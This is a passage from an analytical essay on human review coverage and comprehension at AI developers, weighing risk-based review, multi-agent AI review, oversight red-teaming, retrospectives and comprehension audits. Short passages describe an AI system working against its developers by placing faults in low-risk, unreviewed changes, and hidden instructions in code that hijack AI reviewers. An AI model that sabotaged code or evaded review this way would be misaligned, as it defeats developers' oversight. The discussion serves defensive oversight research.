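Better code would make low coverage less harmful, though it would not raise coverage. Suppose a substantive review catches 60% of the faults in a change and nothing else catches any. At 39% coverage, 77% of faults get through, and at 10.5% coverage, 94% do. Developers and their tools would have to introduce 18% fewer faults per change to keep the number that escape per change at its old level. But the company would be making 6.2 times as many changes as in early 2025, so faults per change would have to fall by about 87% to keep the total number of escaped faults from rising.

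Anthropic expects Claude to write better code than its engineers within the year. Developers can also improve code before a reviewer sees it. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 27% of respondents put self-review before submission among the two organisational or workflow changes that helped most, more than chose any other change.

Smaller changes would improve review coverage only if they took less time per line to review, or if AI tools wrote less code for the same task. If a team just splits every pull request in half, reviewers can handle twice as many, but twice as many arrive, so coverage stays the same.

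If reviewers chose changes by risk, safety would depend less on the share of changes they reviewed. If the riskiest tenth of changes contained half of the serious faults, 11% coverage would be enough to examine that half, provided reviewers could identify those changes in advance. AI has made one of the usual cues, trust in the author, less useful because a trusted author may not have read the code.

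More reliable AI reviewers could replace some of the missing human reviews, though the best tools in recent tests found only about a third of known defects. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree before a change is accepted. If three tools each find a third of the defects and their misses are unrelated, they miss (2/3)³, or 30%, together. If all three miss the same defects, they still miss 67%. Monperrus acknowledges that an agent may overlook the weaknesses that its own family of models tends to write. Whether or not the misses overlap, someone has to deal with the false alarms from all three tools.

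A company can also decide to stop reviewing most changes, as StrongDM did. The share of changes that people review then depends on that policy rather than on the number of reviewers.

### What coverage can't measure

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the development process and using that understanding to control it. A written comment is weak evidence of either, because a reviewer can correct a variable name without knowing what the function does.

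Reviewers' understanding could also decline while coverage stays the same. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield report that the developers who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. If the same happens on the job, a team could keep commenting on 40% of its pull requests while its reviewers become less able to judge them.

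A malicious contributor, or an AI system working against its developers, could deliberately put a fault where review is weakest. With 21% coverage and reviews that catch 60% of faults, a reviewer has a 13% chance of catching a fault in a randomly chosen change, but no chance of catching one in a type of change that always skips review. Choosing which changes to review by risk therefore helps against accidental faults, but it lets an attacker avoid review by using changes rated low-risk, unless reviewers also check some of those at random.

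AI reviewers add another weakness. Monperrus notes that an attacker can hide instructions to the AI reviewer in the submitted code, and that no complete defence against this exists.

A company can measure its protection against deliberate faults by planting some. Chan and colleagues propose "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and checks whether its normal safeguards catch the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues object that this mostly tests automated safeguards and does little to test whether the people involved understand the work. Including human reviewers who don't know which changes are planted would partly address this objection.

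### A minimum level of comprehension

Some researchers want to test people's understanding directly. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a level of understanding below which human oversight exists in name only. According to Bodkin and colleagues, the proposal is to test people periodically without AI help and to have their institution act when they fall short.

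The threshold is hard to set because someone who approves a change to a website's layout needs to know much less than someone who approves a change to how a company trains its models. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that Lin and colleagues don't specify how a leading AI developer would apply the test or what work would have to stop after a failure.

### Retrospectives on missed defects

Chan and colleagues suggest an oversight effectiveness retrospective, in which an organisation works out how much human and automated review each known defect received and tracks, by severity, how often defects occur and how long they take to find.

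Suppose a company finds 50 serious faults after merging, and 30 of them were in changes that no person had reviewed. If 32% of all changes had no human review, the fault rate in those changes was

(30 / 32) / (20 / 68) = 3.2

times the rate in the reviewed ones. Teams usually skip review for changes that look safe, so a gap in this direction would be strong evidence that human review prevents faults. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because review could be bringing risky changes down to the level of safe ones. Few of the studies of AI-written code connect review with later faults in this way, although companies already hold most of the necessary records.

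However, the result arrives late and includes only faults that someone has found, so it would not include a well-hidden deliberate fault. Chan and colleagues rate retrospectives as the most work of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Tracking how researchers spend their time is one of the simpler measures.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose something closer to an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it before telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting at short notice, where the team spends up to about ninety minutes explaining how the work was designed, what the code does, how it can fail and why they made their choices. The team may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer questions. No single person has to know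 everything, as long as someone on the team can explain each important part.

The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the unit can lose its permission to release anything and may have to withdraw earlier releases. The main difference from the other proposals is that the company commits in advance to what happens when understanding is inadequate.

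Auditors can examine only a small sample, so the scheme is meant to detect widespread loss of understanding. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of at least one failure | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 |

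The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 12.5%, and 17 audits have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure instead of 99%.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that teams could meet the standard even if nobody fully understands modern AI systems, because it covers what people built and how they tested it and doesn't require them to explain why a model behaves as it does. Short notice and follow-up questions make it harder for teams to cram before the meeting, and auditors are supposed to judge what the team understood when it approved the work. The proposal holds teams jointly responsible and bars companies from punishing staff for the results, to avoid making scapegoats of individual engineers.

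The auditors' independence is harder to secure. They may depend on the audited company for income or access, and may face pressure from its release schedule. Bodkin and colleagues favour mandatory audits by outsiders whom the company can't choose. They admit that the few organisations able to do this work now rely mostly on AI developers' voluntary cooperation, so it is unclear whether these organisations are free to report failures.

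Monperrus's argument leads to a more basic objection, that human understanding may be unnecessary if agents check code better than people do. Bodkin and colleagues answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that people should stay responsible until someone makes a strong case that it is. The two positions differ mainly on who has the burden of proof. Monperrus's position is reasonable for a routine change that is easy to undo, but the case for requiring understanding is much stronger for a change to how a company trains or monitors its next model, where a mistake may be difficult or impossible to detect later.

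Nobody has tried comprehension audits at an AI developer. Bodkin and colleagues outline a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting onboarding and setting up access. They recognise that a pilot with few or no failures would be ambiguous, because the staff might understand their work well or the audits might be too easy to pass. The pilot could reduce this doubt by including some audits in which, without the auditors knowing, capable engineers explain work they had no part in. If those engineers passed as often as the people who did the work, the audit would be measuring general expertise or fluency.
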